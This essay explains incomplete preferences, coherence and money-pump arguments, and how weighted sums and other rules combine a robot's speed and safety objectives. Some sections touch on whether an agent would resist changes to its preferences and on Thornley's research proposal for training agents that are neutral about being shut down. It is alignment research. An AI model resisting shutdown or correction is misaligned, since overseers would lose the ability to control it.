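Suppose John and David get three chances to swap their current pizza for a randomly chosen one, and they swap only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they can never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, because John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni.

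So they sign a contract before any offers arrive. John gives up his veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David gives up his on swapping anchovy for pepperoni. Together they now have a complete ranking, with sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

This deal could be unfair to one of them. If opportunities to swap anchovy for pepperoni were much more common than opportunities to swap mushroom for anchovy, David would lose a lot of anchovy and get little back. Wentworth and Lorell therefore randomize whether each concession takes effect, once, when the deal is signed. They choose the probabilities so that the expected amount of anchovy stays the same.

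They give no figures for this step, but a simple case shows how it works. Suppose the pair start with cheese, and each of the three offers is equally likely to be mushroom, pepperoni, anchovy or sausage. The chances of ending up with each topping, in sixty-fourths, are:

| Who gives up a veto | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 14 | 9 | 37 |
| John only | 1 | 13 | 13 | 37 |
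| David only | 4 | 19 | 4 | 37 |
| Both | 1 | 19 | 7 | 37 |
| John for certain, David with probability 2/3 | 1 | 17 | 9 | 37 |

If both give up their vetoes for certain, anchovy drops from 9 to 7. If only John does, it rises to 13. If John's concession is certain and David's takes effect with probability q, the chance of anchovy is 13 − 6q, which equals the original 9 when q is 2/3. Compared with no contract, this moves 3/64 of probability from mushroom to pepperoni and changes nothing else. Both gain, and would do so however much John hated anchovy, because its probability has not changed.

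The contract has to be binding, because John would do better by keeping his veto whatever David did. If David gave up his veto for certain, John's expected utility would be 3.39 if he kept his own and 3.34 if he gave it up. If David kept his veto, the figures would be 3.23 and 3.16. David is in the same position, so without a way to commit themselves, both would keep their vetoes. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that bargaining could break down.

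### Strongly incomplete preferences

Wentworth and Lorell call preferences strongly incomplete when the agent prefers one option to a second and has no preference between either of them and a third. Pepperoni, mushroom and anchovy fit this description, and so do A+, A and B. The small-improvement test checks for this pattern.

Wentworth and Lorell claim that an agent with strongly incomplete preferences can always find a contract, possibly a randomised one, that moves some probability from a less preferred option to a more preferred one. If an agent's preferences are not strongly incomplete, a utility function can represent them by treating unranked options as tied. This happens in the one case in three where David keeps his veto. Pepperoni and anchovy remain unranked, but both now rank above mushroom and below sausage, so they can be given the same utility. Wentworth and Lorell conclude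 that "non-dominated strategy implies utility maximization", meaning that only a utility maximiser has preferences that no further contract would improve.

Wentworth and Lorell present this as an intuitive sketch and hope that someone else will make it rigorous. One of several weaknesses they list is that the members consider only the next pizza when they trade but look far ahead when they sign the contract. They call this "inconsistent myopia" and think it can still be realistic, for example when a designer, evolution or a training process shapes the preferences of an agent that then acts short-sightedly.

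If the members also looked ahead while trading, the value of a pizza would depend on what they could swap it for. Mushroom would be worth a lot if many vegetarians nearby wanted to trade away their sausage pizzas. Its value would fall as time ran out, or if there were fewer vegetarians than expected. The contract would then have to be a policy that adapts to events rather than a fixed ranking.

The members may also disagree about which offers are likely. The probability of 2/3 is right only for the offers assumed above. If John and David expected different offers, there might be no probabilities that both would accept. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance between the members might solve this.

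### Whether the contract gains anything

In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replies that the losses come from the veto rule, which is only one way to act on incomplete preferences. Suppose the robot holds A and can reach A+ only through B. The Caprice Rule also forbids an agent to settle for an option when it could still get one it prefers. A robot that looks ahead and follows the rule therefore swaps A for B without any contract and finishes with either B or A+. A myopic robot that vetoes the first swap ends up with A, but it doesn't know that it could have had A+, so it has no reason to change its preferences.

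The remaining case is a far-sighted designer who sets the preferences of a myopic agent. Thornley accepts that the designer can gain in this case, but points out that people usually draw a different conclusion from coherence arguments, namely that a capable agent would come to maximise utility by its own reasoning.

He also argues that even the designer sometimes gains nothing. Suppose a myopic robot first picks A or B. Half the time, picking B leads to a further choice between B and A+, and half the time, picking A leads to a further choice between A and B+. Whether the designer makes the robot pick A or B, it misses an upgrade half the time. But he overlooks the further choice, where a robot that picks at random between unranked options will turn down half the upgrades it reaches. In this example, the designer could do better by completing the robot's preferences, tossing a coin once to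 give it either a ranking that puts A+ above B and B above A, or one that puts B+ above A and A above B. The robot's expected scores on both speed and safety would then rise from 6.125 to 6.25.

Wentworth replied to Thornley that an agent can plan ahead and still not know which trades it will be offered, and that small decision trees make this easy to miss. Thornley answers that the agent can treat an uncertain offer as a lottery. If the robot holds A and thinks it has an even chance of being offered A+ after swapping to B, then swapping has expected scores of (6.5, 6), assuming it would take A+. Keeping A has scores of (10, 2). The robot doesn't rank these options, so keeping A isn't a mistake by its own standards.

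Thornley seems right about an agent that can compare whole plans, including plans that involve tossing coins, because such an agent can achieve by planning what the contract would achieve. The contract helps agents that can't plan so thoroughly, which includes most real agents. Even for them, a better planner might be an alternative to a complete ranking.

Wentworth also observed that the agents in Thornley's examples never actively prefer to keep their gaps, and Thornley concedes that this is a problem. An agent that prefers A+ to A has a reason to resist any change that would reverse this preference, because it would then choose A over A+. An agent that doesn't rank A against B has no such reason to resist coming to prefer A, because it would still only make choices it already finds acceptable. If something else led it towards a complete ranking, such as a small saving in computation, its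 preferences would give it no reason to resist. Thornley mentions Tim L. Williamson's argument that closing a gap leads to other choices that look bad beforehand, but a short version of it did not convince him.

### Losing unranked pairs along the way

An agent that never decides to complete its preferences might still lose its unranked pairs one by one. Petersen calls this trammelling, which happens when repeated choices shrink the set of options the agent may choose. He asks whether it results from Dynamic Strong Maximality, his rule against plans worse than one the agent could have followed.

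Petersen argues that no trammelling occurs if the agent knows which choices and chance events may lie ahead. This part is a conceptual argument, not a theorem. His example is a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict which one it will reach. But it could have set off in either direction, so walking towards the hay doesn't show that it prefers hay.

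The agent may also discover choices that it hadn't foreseen. Petersen proves that if these choices involve only options it already knew about, it can still choose as freely among the acceptable ones as before, though his proofs here leave out chance events. Suppose the robot is choosing between A and B, heads for B, and finds on arrival that it could still switch to A. It may either stay with B or switch.

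New options can cause trammelling. Suppose a robot gives up A+ for B, having never considered A. If someone then offers it A in exchange for B, it must refuse to avoid ending up with something worse than the A+ it gave up. The robot is no longer free to choose between A and B, although it still doesn't rank them.

Petersen proves that this has a limit. If the options fall into classes such that the agent can rank any two in the same class but no two from different classes, at least one option per class remains open to an arbitrary choice, however many decisions the agent faces. Under bare dominance, the robot's policies form three classes: A with A+, B with B+, and C with D. So at least A+, B+ and C remain open.

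Many sets of options can't be sorted like this. Suppose we add a policy under which the robot crashes immediately and scores zero on everything. It ranks below both A and B, so it would have to share a class with each of them, but A and B must be in different classes. Similarly, the pizza options can't be sorted because everyone ranks sausage first. The robot's original policies can't be sorted either if the weights are limited to between 0.4 and 0.6, because A and B then both rank above C.

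Another of Petersen's results requires only transitive preferences, not classes. When the available options are all unranked against one another, and none is worse than any other option in the whole set, the choice among them stays arbitrary. The result covers A+, B+ and C even with the crash policy on the list, and it covers A+ and B+ under the narrower range of weights. It doesn't cover A and B if A+ is in the set, which is why the robot in the earlier example stopped choosing arbitrarily between them.

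### Permitted choices and actual ones

Commenting on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objects that the argument about known choices removes the problem only by definition. As he understands the rule, the agent picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. If so, the agent still completes its preferences, but all at once at time zero. Wentworth says a designer cares about what the agent does after that, not about what it was once permitted to do.

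Petersen answers with Richard Bradley's point that a choice shows only that the agent's preferences allow it. A robot that takes B when offered A, A+ and B might take A+ the next time. Following a plan does not change which plans are permitted. Petersen adds that an agent choosing a plan has no reason to shift probability from one permitted option to another.

Whether the robot would complete its preferences depends largely on which of Petersen's three kinds of chooser it is. Wentworth's description fits a resolute robot, which picks a plan and sticks to it. A naive robot picks again at every step, so it can set off to follow A and switch to B later, as long as it hasn't already passed up something better than B. If the designer wants the robot to stay open to both, a naive robot looks like the better choice. Petersen's guarantees against losses cover it too, under the condition on probabilities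 described earlier.

However, the rule can force even a naive robot's first move. Suppose it can keep A, or take B and then perhaps swap B for A+. Every plan that keeps A is worse than the plan that ends with A+, so the robot must take B. Another commenter put a case like this to Petersen, who replied that the robot may still finish with either B or A+. That is true, but the robot has reliably moved from A to B, two policies it doesn't rank, because it could then get A+. This matters if the designer wanted it not to steer between them.

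Wentworth makes the same point with probabilities in *What's Hard About the Shutdown Problem* (2023). An agent could commit itself to some swaps from A to B and some from B to A+, with probabilities that keep the total share of B the same. The agent would prefer the result. But if the town wants the robot to follow B on school days, the robot could follow B on as many days as before and still move some of those days to the holidays, when following B helps nobody.

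In the discussion of that essay, Thornley grants that an agent that avoids losses will act as if it had completed its preferences when it faces a money pump. He leaves open whether it would also do so in other situations. The robot might reliably choose B over A in a money pump and still be unwilling to give up anything to make B more likely than A elsewhere.

### Whether training would close the gaps

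None of this shows what a real training process would do, but the contract argument gives some reason to expect training to close gaps in an agent's preferences, because training can act as the far-sighted designer. If a myopic agent keeps missing upgrades and gets less reward as a result, training will favour changes that make it miss fewer. Thornley accepts that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's parameters step by step, might make incomplete preferences hard to achieve, even though he thinks coherence arguments don't.

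Wentworth goes further and guesses, without proof, that a single-number reward can't encourage an agent to have a gap. This is plausible if the reward depends only on the option the agent ends up with, because A+ must then earn more than A, so the two can't both earn the same as B. It is less obvious if the reward also depends on the pattern of the agent's choices, such as whether it varies between A and B over many trials.

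Markets provide some indirect evidence. According to Wentworth and Lorell, most economists deny that a real market behaves like a single utility maximiser. Wentworth and Lorell challenge this view by arguing that if contracts that benefited everyone were cheap and easy to find, someone should have made money by arranging them. But the lack of such contracts could equally mean that they cost more than they bring in. One commenter cites the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that private information can prevent two people from making a trade that would benefit both. The parts of a single machine may have less private information than traders do, so markets are weak evidence about the robot.

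*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024) describes Thornley's proposal to train agents to have a preferential gap, so that they are neutral about when they get shut down. Thornley hypothesizes that an agent trained to choose at random between certain options will also be unwilling to give anything up to get one of them instead of another. People who choose at random between options usually won't give anything up for one of them, but a network could choose at random between A and B in training and still give something up to get A elsewhere.

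The 2023 exchange between Wentworth, Thornley and Petersen was theoretical, and nobody in it reported a trained system that had kept or lost its unranked pairs. To test whether a system would keep them, one could train a robot not to rank A against B, keep training it on other tasks where planning helps, and then offer it A, B and A+ again. One would also need to check whether the robot would now give up some speed or safety to change which of A and B it was likely to get.

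## What a weighted sum does to a trade-off

Most learning algorithms need a single reward, so a designer with two objectives usually rewards the robot for their weighted sum,

w × speed + (1 − w) × safety,

and the robot follows whichever policy has the highest sum. As Roijers and colleagues explain, weighting the rewards at each step and then adding them up over time gives the same total as adding up each objective first and weighting afterwards. The designer can therefore feed the weighted reward to any standard algorithm. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) finds the method everywhere in the field and gives two reasons, that it is simple to program and that people can interpret the weights. The weights do have an exact meaning, but it may not be the one the designer has in mind.

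### One completion among many

A weighted sum with positive weights always gives a completion of the Pareto relation, but a zero weight can lose a preference, such as the one for A+ over A. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) proves the matching result about choices, that the policy with the highest sum is always undominated when the weights are positive. With a zero weight, it's certain only that no other policy is better on every objective.

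Nobody can recover the original preferences from the completion, and even the size of a lead doesn't show which rankings came from dominance. At w = 0.6, A leads B by 1.6 and C leads D by only 1, but A's lead disappears if w drops to 0.5, while C leads D by 1 at every weight. A designer who chose 0.6 would get these same sums whether they were certain of it, thought anything from 0.55 to 0.7 was acceptable, or guessed.

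### A constant exchange rate

One more unit of speed adds w to the sum, and one less unit of safety subtracts 1 − w. The sum therefore stays the same when the robot gives up w/(1 − w) units of safety for one more unit of speed. A unit of speed is worth 1 unit of safety at w = 0.5, 1.5 units at w = 0.6, and 9 units at w = 0.9.

A weighted sum trades safety for speed at the same rate at every level of both. At w = 0.5, the robot will give up a point of safety for a point of speed whether its safety would fall from 10 to 9 or from 2 to 1. Many designers would accept the first trade and refuse the second, and no weight represents that preference. Luo and Pappas (2026) give an engineering example in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, where each extra message a device sends causes more wear, and so adds more to maintenance costs, than the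 one before. A fixed maintenance cost per message is therefore wrong at almost every level of use.

A constant rate also means that enough speed can make up for any loss of safety. At w = 0.1, a point of safety is worth nine points of speed, but A would still score higher than B if its speed rose above 74. In general, a weighted sum can't guarantee that safety always comes first. If the robot's speed is limited, though, a small enough w will put safety first for a fixed list of policies.

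A constant rate of exchange between objectives is sometimes right. Roijers and colleagues describe a mine that yields several minerals, where each weight is the price of a kilo of that mineral. As long as the mine is too small to affect prices, the weighted sum is what the output would sell for.

### Changing the units changes the trade-off

The exchange rate between objectives depends on their units. Halving the unit of safety, as in the earlier example, doubles every safety score and breaks the tie between A and B at w = 0.5 in B's favour. The weights haven't changed, but a point of speed is now worth only half as much safety as before. To keep the old trade-off, the designer has to raise w to 2/3. In general, if every safety score gets k times larger, the weight on speed has to change from w to kw/(1 − w + kw). Adding a constant to an objective doesn't change the ranking, because it shifts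 every policy's sum equally.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) warn in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that an objective on a much larger scale can dominate the sum even if its weight is small. Suppose the designer records safety in thousandths of a point and gives it a weight of 0.1. B's sum is then about 1,002 and A's is 209, and the robot will give up 111 points of speed for one original point of safety. A weight of about 0.001 on safety would restore an even trade. A mine owner would notice at once if someone had used the price of a gram for a kilo, but a designer who reads 0.1 as "safety counts a little" has no obvious reason to try 0.001.

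Automatic rescaling can remove the arbitrary units. *In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Terekhov and Gulcehre, 2024) uses PopArt, which tracks the average and spread of each objective's values during training and adjusts for them, to stop objectives with larger scales from getting an unfair advantage. But rescaling introduces a new exchange rate between the objectives, which depends on how widely their scores happen to vary.

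A simpler rescaling, which sets each objective's lowest score on the menu to 0 and its highest to 1, shows the problem. A becomes (1, 0) and B becomes (0, 1), so they tie at equal weights. If the robot can also stay in the depot, which scores (0, 11), A is still (1, 0), but B becomes about (0.2, 0.89). B now beats A by 0.54 to 0.5, although nothing about A or B has changed and the robot doesn't choose the new option.

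### Tuning the weights for a balanced policy

In the original units, the robot follows B at any weight below 0.5 and A at any weight above 0.5. It never follows C, which always scores at least one point lower than the better of A and B.

A designer who wants a balanced robot will probably start with equal weights, which produce a tie between the two extremes. With a weight of 0.49 on speed, the robot crawls and stops at every driveway, and at 0.51 it drives fast and cuts corners. Smaller steps, such as 0.499 and 0.501, give the same two extremes, no matter how small they are. Equal weights make one unit of each objective worth the same, but they don't make the resulting policy balanced.

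C would win at some weight only if its scores totalled more than 12. A version that scored (6.1, 6.1) would win only between w = 0.4875 and w = 0.5125, and one that scored (7, 7) would win between 0.375 and 0.625. So a designer can easily miss a compromise that some weights select. Most of the search is also wasted, because with C's original scores every weight below 0.5 gives B again. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), a comparison of methods for multi-objective reinforcement learning, found this in experiments, where many different weight settings led to solutions the search had already reached.

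How abrupt the switch is depends on how many separate decisions the robot makes. Li and colleagues prove that neighbouring corners of the frontier almost always belong to policies that differ in the agent's action in just one state. A and B could be such neighbours if the robot picked one driving style at the depot and kept it all day.

Suppose instead that the robot can choose a style for each of two roads. Driving fast on an industrial road gains 5 points of speed and loses 2 of safety. Driving fast past a school gains 3 points of speed and loses 6 of safety. Driving fast on both roads gives A and driving slowly on both gives B, but the robot can also drive fast on the industrial road and slowly past the school. This policy scores (7, 8) and has the highest weighted sum at every weight between 2/7 and 2/3, so the designer would find it easily. If the two roads were identical, with a gain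 of 4 and a loss of 4 on each, the robot would switch styles on both at w = 0.5 and the sudden jump would return.

Real robots make many decisions with different trade-offs, so their behaviour should usually change in smaller steps as the weights change, though one decision can still make a large difference. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* covers systems that take the weights as an input. Users of these systems can change the weights during a task without retraining, but the change may have no effect over some ranges, and at some points a tiny change may greatly alter the behaviour.

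### Why some undominated policies are out of reach

On a graph with speed on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, each policy is a point. If speed has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, policies with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line that falls by w/(1 − w) units of safety for each unit of speed. The highest sum is at the last policy the line touches as it slides up and to the right without changing slope. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) describes the general version, which replaces the line with a flat surface when there are more than two objectives.

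The convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the points. The last point the sliding line touches is always on the band. On the upper right, the band runs straight from A to B, along the line where speed and safety add up to 12. C's scores add up to 10, so C lies inside the band. Changing w tilts the line, but no tilt makes C the last point it touches.

C is still on the Pareto frontier because no single policy dominates it. But maximizing a weighted sum in effect also compares C with the points between A and B. The midpoint, (6, 6), is better than C on both objectives, so no choice of weights selects C.

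Someone may have good reason to want a policy in a dent. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, the mine's owner can send the equipment to a site with only the first mineral, a site with only the second, or a site with both but less in total. The owner prefers the third because it partly satisfies clients who want different things. If that site lies in a dent, no set of prices will give it the highest total value.

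### What changes when the robot can randomise

The points between A and B become available if the robot can toss a coin. The coin doesn't have to be fair, since any mix that gives A a probability from 3/8 to 5/8 dominates C.

The delivery robot may not even need a coin. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example by White in which an agent that alternates between two extreme actions does better on both objectives than one that always takes the moderate action. The robot could likewise follow A one day and B the next. If each day counts γ times as much as the day before, alternating dominates following C every day whenever γ is above 0.6. When γ is lower, the first day counts for so much that the robot's total safety stays below what it would be under C.

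If the robot chooses again every time it returns to the depot, the mix has to account for how long each trip takes. Suppose a fast trip takes one hour, a slow trip takes three, and the designer wants the robot to spend half its time on each. The robot then has to choose the fast trip three times out of four. Luo and Pappas give the general formula, which corrects for how often each policy brings the agent back to the point where it chooses.

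The mix should also combine neighbouring policies. In the example with the two different roads, an even mix of A and B still scores (6, 6), which is worse on both objectives than the (7, 8) from driving fast only on the industrial road.

### When the set of achievable scores has no dents

Grand-Clément gives a theorem for agents with finitely many states and actions whose objectives all share one environment, meaning that an action has the same chances of leading to each next state whichever objective we score. The expected scores that the agent can achieve then form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. The agent can reach each corner with a policy that neither randomises nor remembers the past, and every other point with one that randomises but still has no memory.

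The proof uses the frequency with which a policy takes each action in each state, counting later steps for less. The possible frequencies form a polytope because they only have to be nonnegative and satisfy linear equations that balance the visits into and out of each state. A policy's score on one objective is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. Since this operation is linear, and linear operations turn polytopes into polytopes, the possible combinations of scores also form a polytope.

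Grand-Clément's version covers tasks where later rewards count for less. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves a version for tasks with a fixed number of steps. Luo and Pappas prove one for long-run averages, provided that each policy without memory eventually keeps the agent moving among the same group of states, wherever it starts.

When the achievable scores form a polytope, every undominated policy has the highest sum for some set of positive weights. C isn't an exception, since the coin toss now dominates it. But those weights may not single out one policy. At w = 0.5, A, B and every mix of them have a weighted sum of 6, so the even mix is one of infinitely many ties. Qiu and colleagues make this point with a nearly identical example and conclude that weights give poor control over the result. At any other weight, the robot follows A or B. Even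 at 0.5, an algorithm may return one of the two, because some policy without randomness always achieves the highest sum. A designer who wants (6, 6) has to find A and B and then mix them on purpose.

The condition about a shared environment fails if the objectives describe different situations. Suppose the robot must deliver a parcel through one of two doors but can't tell which is unlocked. One objective is its score if the first door is unlocked, and the other is its score if the second is. The delivery is worth 1 through the first door and 4 through the second, and each failed attempt halves the value. A robot without memory that picks a door at random each time may try the same locked door repeatedly, and its expected scores are (2/3, 8/3). A robot that starts with the first door a third of the time, and switches doors if it fails, has expected scores of (2/3, 10/3).

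These numbers come from an example Grand-Clément uses to show that the scores of memoryless policies need not form a convex set when the environments differ. If the agent can use its whole history, the set is convex again, but finding the policy with the highest weighted sum can be computationally intractable, even with two objectives and equal weights.

### Neural networks

Researchers who train neural networks disagree about how much dents matter. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Murillo-González, Ali and Liu, 2026) rejects weighted sums for robots because they can't find policies in a dent, and develops a non-linear rule instead. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (Shu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) keeps weighted sums for simulated walking robots, relying on a theorem by Lu and colleagues that there are no dents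 when the agent can use any policy that depends only on its current state.

Both groups may be right about their own systems, because a network of fixed size can't represent every such policy. If it can learn to drive like A or like B but can't learn to randomise between them, C may lie in a dent. The theorem therefore doesn't fully justify what Shu and colleagues do, but it does mean that nobody can assume a dent without checking for one. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, which is about language models, attributes dents to the complicated relation between a network's parameters and its scores. That relation makes training harder, but whether there's a dent depends only on which scores the network can reach.

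Terekhov and Gulcehre report mildly encouraging results for weighted sums. They trained networks that take the weights as an input, and found that a sufficiently expressive network could cover the whole frontier despite the known limits of the method. In one test, where an agent has to burn more fuel to reach larger treasures, some of their networks produced poor policies when the weight on fuel was close to zero. These were small test problems, so they are limited evidence of how often dents occur in larger systems.

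### Why someone might still want C

The theorem is about expected scores, but no single run of the coin toss produces the average score. With the coin toss, the robot scores either (10, 2) or (2, 10) each day, whereas C always scores (5, 5). If the town can't accept a day with safety below 4, C is always acceptable, but the coin toss fails half the time. The mine owner has a similar reason to prefer the site with both minerals, since a coin toss between the other two would leave one group of clients with nothing.

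Some designers will also rule out randomising. Roijers and colleagues think it may be inappropriate to flip a coin to decide a patient's treatment. Grand-Clément says a randomised policy is hard to explain to practitioners, because part of the decision depends on a random number generator. If the agent may not randomise, the frontier can have dents again.

A designer may prefer C to the coin toss because a safety score of 2 is too high for days as unsafe as A's. Lowering that score solves the problem. With A's safety at −4, no mix of A and B dominates C, and C wins at weights between 0.625 and about 0.64. Rescoring doesn't help a designer who wants speed and safety to be balanced on the same day, because that preference depends on the two scores together, and no change to either scale can represent it. That designer needs a rule other than a weighted sum, applied to each day's scores instead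 of their averages.

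## Other ways of combining objectives, and what one reward can express

A weighted sum can't express a designer's preference for a robot that is fairly fast and fairly safe on the same day. Several other rules can, and most of them select C. These rules also rank every pair of policies or treat them as tied, so they settle the trade-off between speed and safety as a weighted sum does, but with an exchange rate between the two that changes with the scores.

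### Five other rules

- The worst-objective rule, also called maximin, judges each policy by its lower score.
- The product rule multiplies the two scores.
- The Chebyshev rule starts from an ideal point that combines the best speed and the best safety on the menu, here (10, 10). It judges each policy by the larger of its two shortfalls from that point, so a low number is good.
- Lexicographic priority puts one objective first, here safety, and uses the other only to break ties.
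- The threshold rule sets a minimum for safety, here 4, and ranks the policies that meet it by speed. Policies that miss it come last, in order of safety.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, w = 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | A and B tied, C, D |
| Worst objective | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 | C, D, A and B tied |
| Product | 20 | 20 | 25 | 16 | C, A and B tied, D |
| Chebyshev distance | 8 | 8 | 5 | 6 | C, D, A and B tied |
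| Safety, then speed | 2, 10 | 10, 2 | 5, 5 | 4, 4 | B, C, D, A |
| Speed, if safety is at least 4 | fails | 2 | 5 | 4 | C, D, B, A |

Under the product rule, a point of safety is worth one point of speed at C, five points at A and a fifth of a point at B. Under the worst-objective rule, no gain in speed makes up for a loss of safety at A, because safety is the lower score there. Under the threshold rule, safety above 4 adds nothing. A designer who can't name one exchange rate may find it no easier to choose a rule that sets a different rate at every point.

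Some of these rules also lose preferences the robot already had. A+ is faster than A and no less safe, but the lower of its two scores is still 2, so the two policies tie under the worst-objective rule. They also tie under the Chebyshev rule with equal weights, and C ties with a policy that scores (5, 7) under the threshold rule. Lexicographic priority keeps every dominance preference, and so does the product rule as long as all scores are positive.

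The way the designer measures each objective still matters. Doubling every safety score doubles every product, so the order stays the same. But adding 10 to every safety score changes the products for A, B and C to 120, 40 and 75, and A wins. A weighted sum, by contrast, depends on the units but not on the zero point. The Chebyshev rule depends on which options are available. If the robot can also stay in the depot, which scores (0, 11), the ideal point moves to (10, 11), and B is now ahead of A. If safety has lexicographic priority, the depot ranks first and the robot never leaves it.

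The Chebyshev rule is popular because it can find policies in a dent of the frontier. If the speed shortfall has weight w and the safety shortfall has weight 1 − w, the rule picks C when w is between about 0.38 and 0.62, A when w is higher and B when w is lower. A smoothed version, in which the smaller shortfall still counts a little, also restores the preference for A+ over A. *GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the smoothed version to train agents that divide a simulated city's resources among competing demands, because some of its test problems have frontiers with dents.

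### Averaging before or after combining the scores

When a policy's results vary, a designer can average the scores on each objective and then combine the averages, or combine each day's scores and then average the results. The daily coin toss between A and B has average scores of (6, 6), so the minimum of the averages is 6. But the minimum is 2 every day, so the average of the minimums is 2. C gives 5 either way, so a designer who averages first prefers the coin toss, while one who combines first prefers C.

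The product rule also gives different results depending on whether we average or multiply first. The product of the averages is 36, which is above C's product of 25, but the average of the products is 20, which is below it. The order makes no difference for a weighted sum, which is one reason weighted sums are so convenient. Dornheim (2022) writes this out as an equation in *gTLO*.

Averaging each objective over episodes and then combining the averages gives the scalarised expected return, while combining the objectives within each episode and then averaging gives the expected scalarised return. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2020), in *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, suggest combining first when a single outcome matters, as it does to a patient who will undergo a treatment only once. Averaging first makes sense when the mean over many episodes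 matters. A town that counts accidents over a year might average first, while a town that can't accept even one very unsafe day should combine first.

With either order, the robot's preferences lose a property they started with. If the designer averages first, the worst-objective rule gives A and B 2 each and their mix 6. This violates independence, which requires a mix of two equally good options to be exactly as good as either. If the designer combines first, the preferences satisfy independence, because they maximise the expected value of one number. But they rank C above the coin toss, even though the coin toss has higher expected scores on both objectives.

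### Why learning step by step relies on addition

Standard reinforcement learning algorithms such as Q-learning estimate how much reward each action will lead to by adding the immediate reward to the discounted value of the best next action. This works if the best way to continue doesn't depend on the rewards the agent has already collected. As Dornheim points out, non-linear rules for combining objectives break that assumption.

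Suppose the robot makes two trips, and the designer judges it by the lower of its total speed and total safety. The first trip scores either (3, 1) or (1, 3) for speed and safety, depending on traffic. For the second trip, the robot can choose between (2, 0) and (0, 2). After (3, 1), the safe choice brings the totals to (3, 3) and the fast choice brings them to (5, 1), so the robot should make the safe choice. After (1, 3), it should make the fast one. The right choice depends on how the first trip went, so a robot that sees only the road ahead can't choose correctly in both cases. Rewarding each trip by its own lower score doesn't help, because (2, 0) and (0, 2) both earn 0.

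The usual fix is to have the robot track its totals so far and treat them as part of its situation. It can then learn the right action for each set of totals, though it has many more situations to learn. This is enough when the designer combines the objectives before averaging, but it can fail when the designer averages first and chance affects what happens.

### A threshold that leads to a worse policy

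Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley show the failure with a small problem called Space Traders. An agent flies to another planet and back, choosing one of three routes each way. The times are averages that include failed flights.

| Route | Outward success | Outward time | Return success | Return time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 100% | 12 | 100% | 10 |
| Direct | 90% | 5.5 | 90% | 7.9 |
| Teleport | 85% | 0 | 85% | 0 |

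The agent should minimize its average time while completing more than 88% of its missions. The best of the nine fixed plans is to go out directly and come back indirectly, which succeeds on 90% of missions and takes 14.5 units of time.

An agent that learns action by action finds a different plan. Once it has reached the other planet, it chooses the direct route home, because that route's 90% chance of success meets the threshold and it is faster than the indirect route. With that return route, flying out directly would succeed only 81% of the time overall and teleporting out only 76.5%, so the agent flies out indirectly. This plan also succeeds 90% of the time but takes 19.9 units, so the best plan dominates it.

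Keeping a record of past rewards doesn't solve the problem. When the agent decides how to get home, it has survived the outward flight, so its record contains no failure. But the threshold applies to all missions, including those that failed on the way out. A method that judges whole plans can avoid this mistake, as can a planner that knows all the probabilities. If the agent may also randomise at the start, it can teleport out on 65% of missions and fly out indirectly on the rest, always coming home indirectly. That succeeds about 90.3% of the time and takes about 13.2 units, which beats every fixed plan that meets the threshold.

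Petersen's three kinds of chooser also fit this example. A resolute agent picks the best plan and keeps to it. A sophisticated agent predicts that it will fly home directly and ends up with the dominated plan. A naive agent sets out on the best plan, changes its mind on the other planet and completes only 81% of its missions. All three have complete preferences, and the losses here come from a rule that violates independence. A complete ranking therefore does not by itself protect an agent from losses over a sequence of choices.

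### Which rankings a single reward can reproduce

A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the agent's current situation and action, or more broadly on its latest step. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider any rule that turns several objectives into a complete ranking of policies. They prove that if a scalar Markovian reward reproduces that ranking, so does a weighted sum of the objectives' rewards. A designer therefore cannot replace one of these rules with a single Markovian reward unless a weighted sum would also work.

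The proof again uses action frequencies, because a policy's total reward and its score on each objective are both linear functions of them. If a ranking depends only on the scores, policies with the same scores must earn the same total reward. A linear function that always gives such policies the same value must be a weighted sum of the scores, plus a constant.

Suppose a single reward reproduced the worst-objective rule for all of the delivery robot's policies, including random ones. A and B tie under the rule, so they would earn the same reward, and so would every mix of them. But if the designer averages each objective before taking the worst, the rule ranks the even mix above both A and B, so no single reward can reproduce it.

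A weighted sum fails to express lexicographic priority for a different reason. For any fixed list of policies, a small enough weight on speed puts safety first, but no positive weight is small enough once the robot can randomise freely. For example, a mix of A and B can have an average safety of 4.99 and an average speed of 7.01. C has a safety of 5, so it should rank above this mix, but a weighted sum ranks the mix higher if the weight on speed is above about 0.005. For any smaller positive weight, there is a mix with safety even closer to 5 that the sum wrongly ranks above C. A weight of zero ranks these cases correctly, but then speed can't break ties between equally safe policies.

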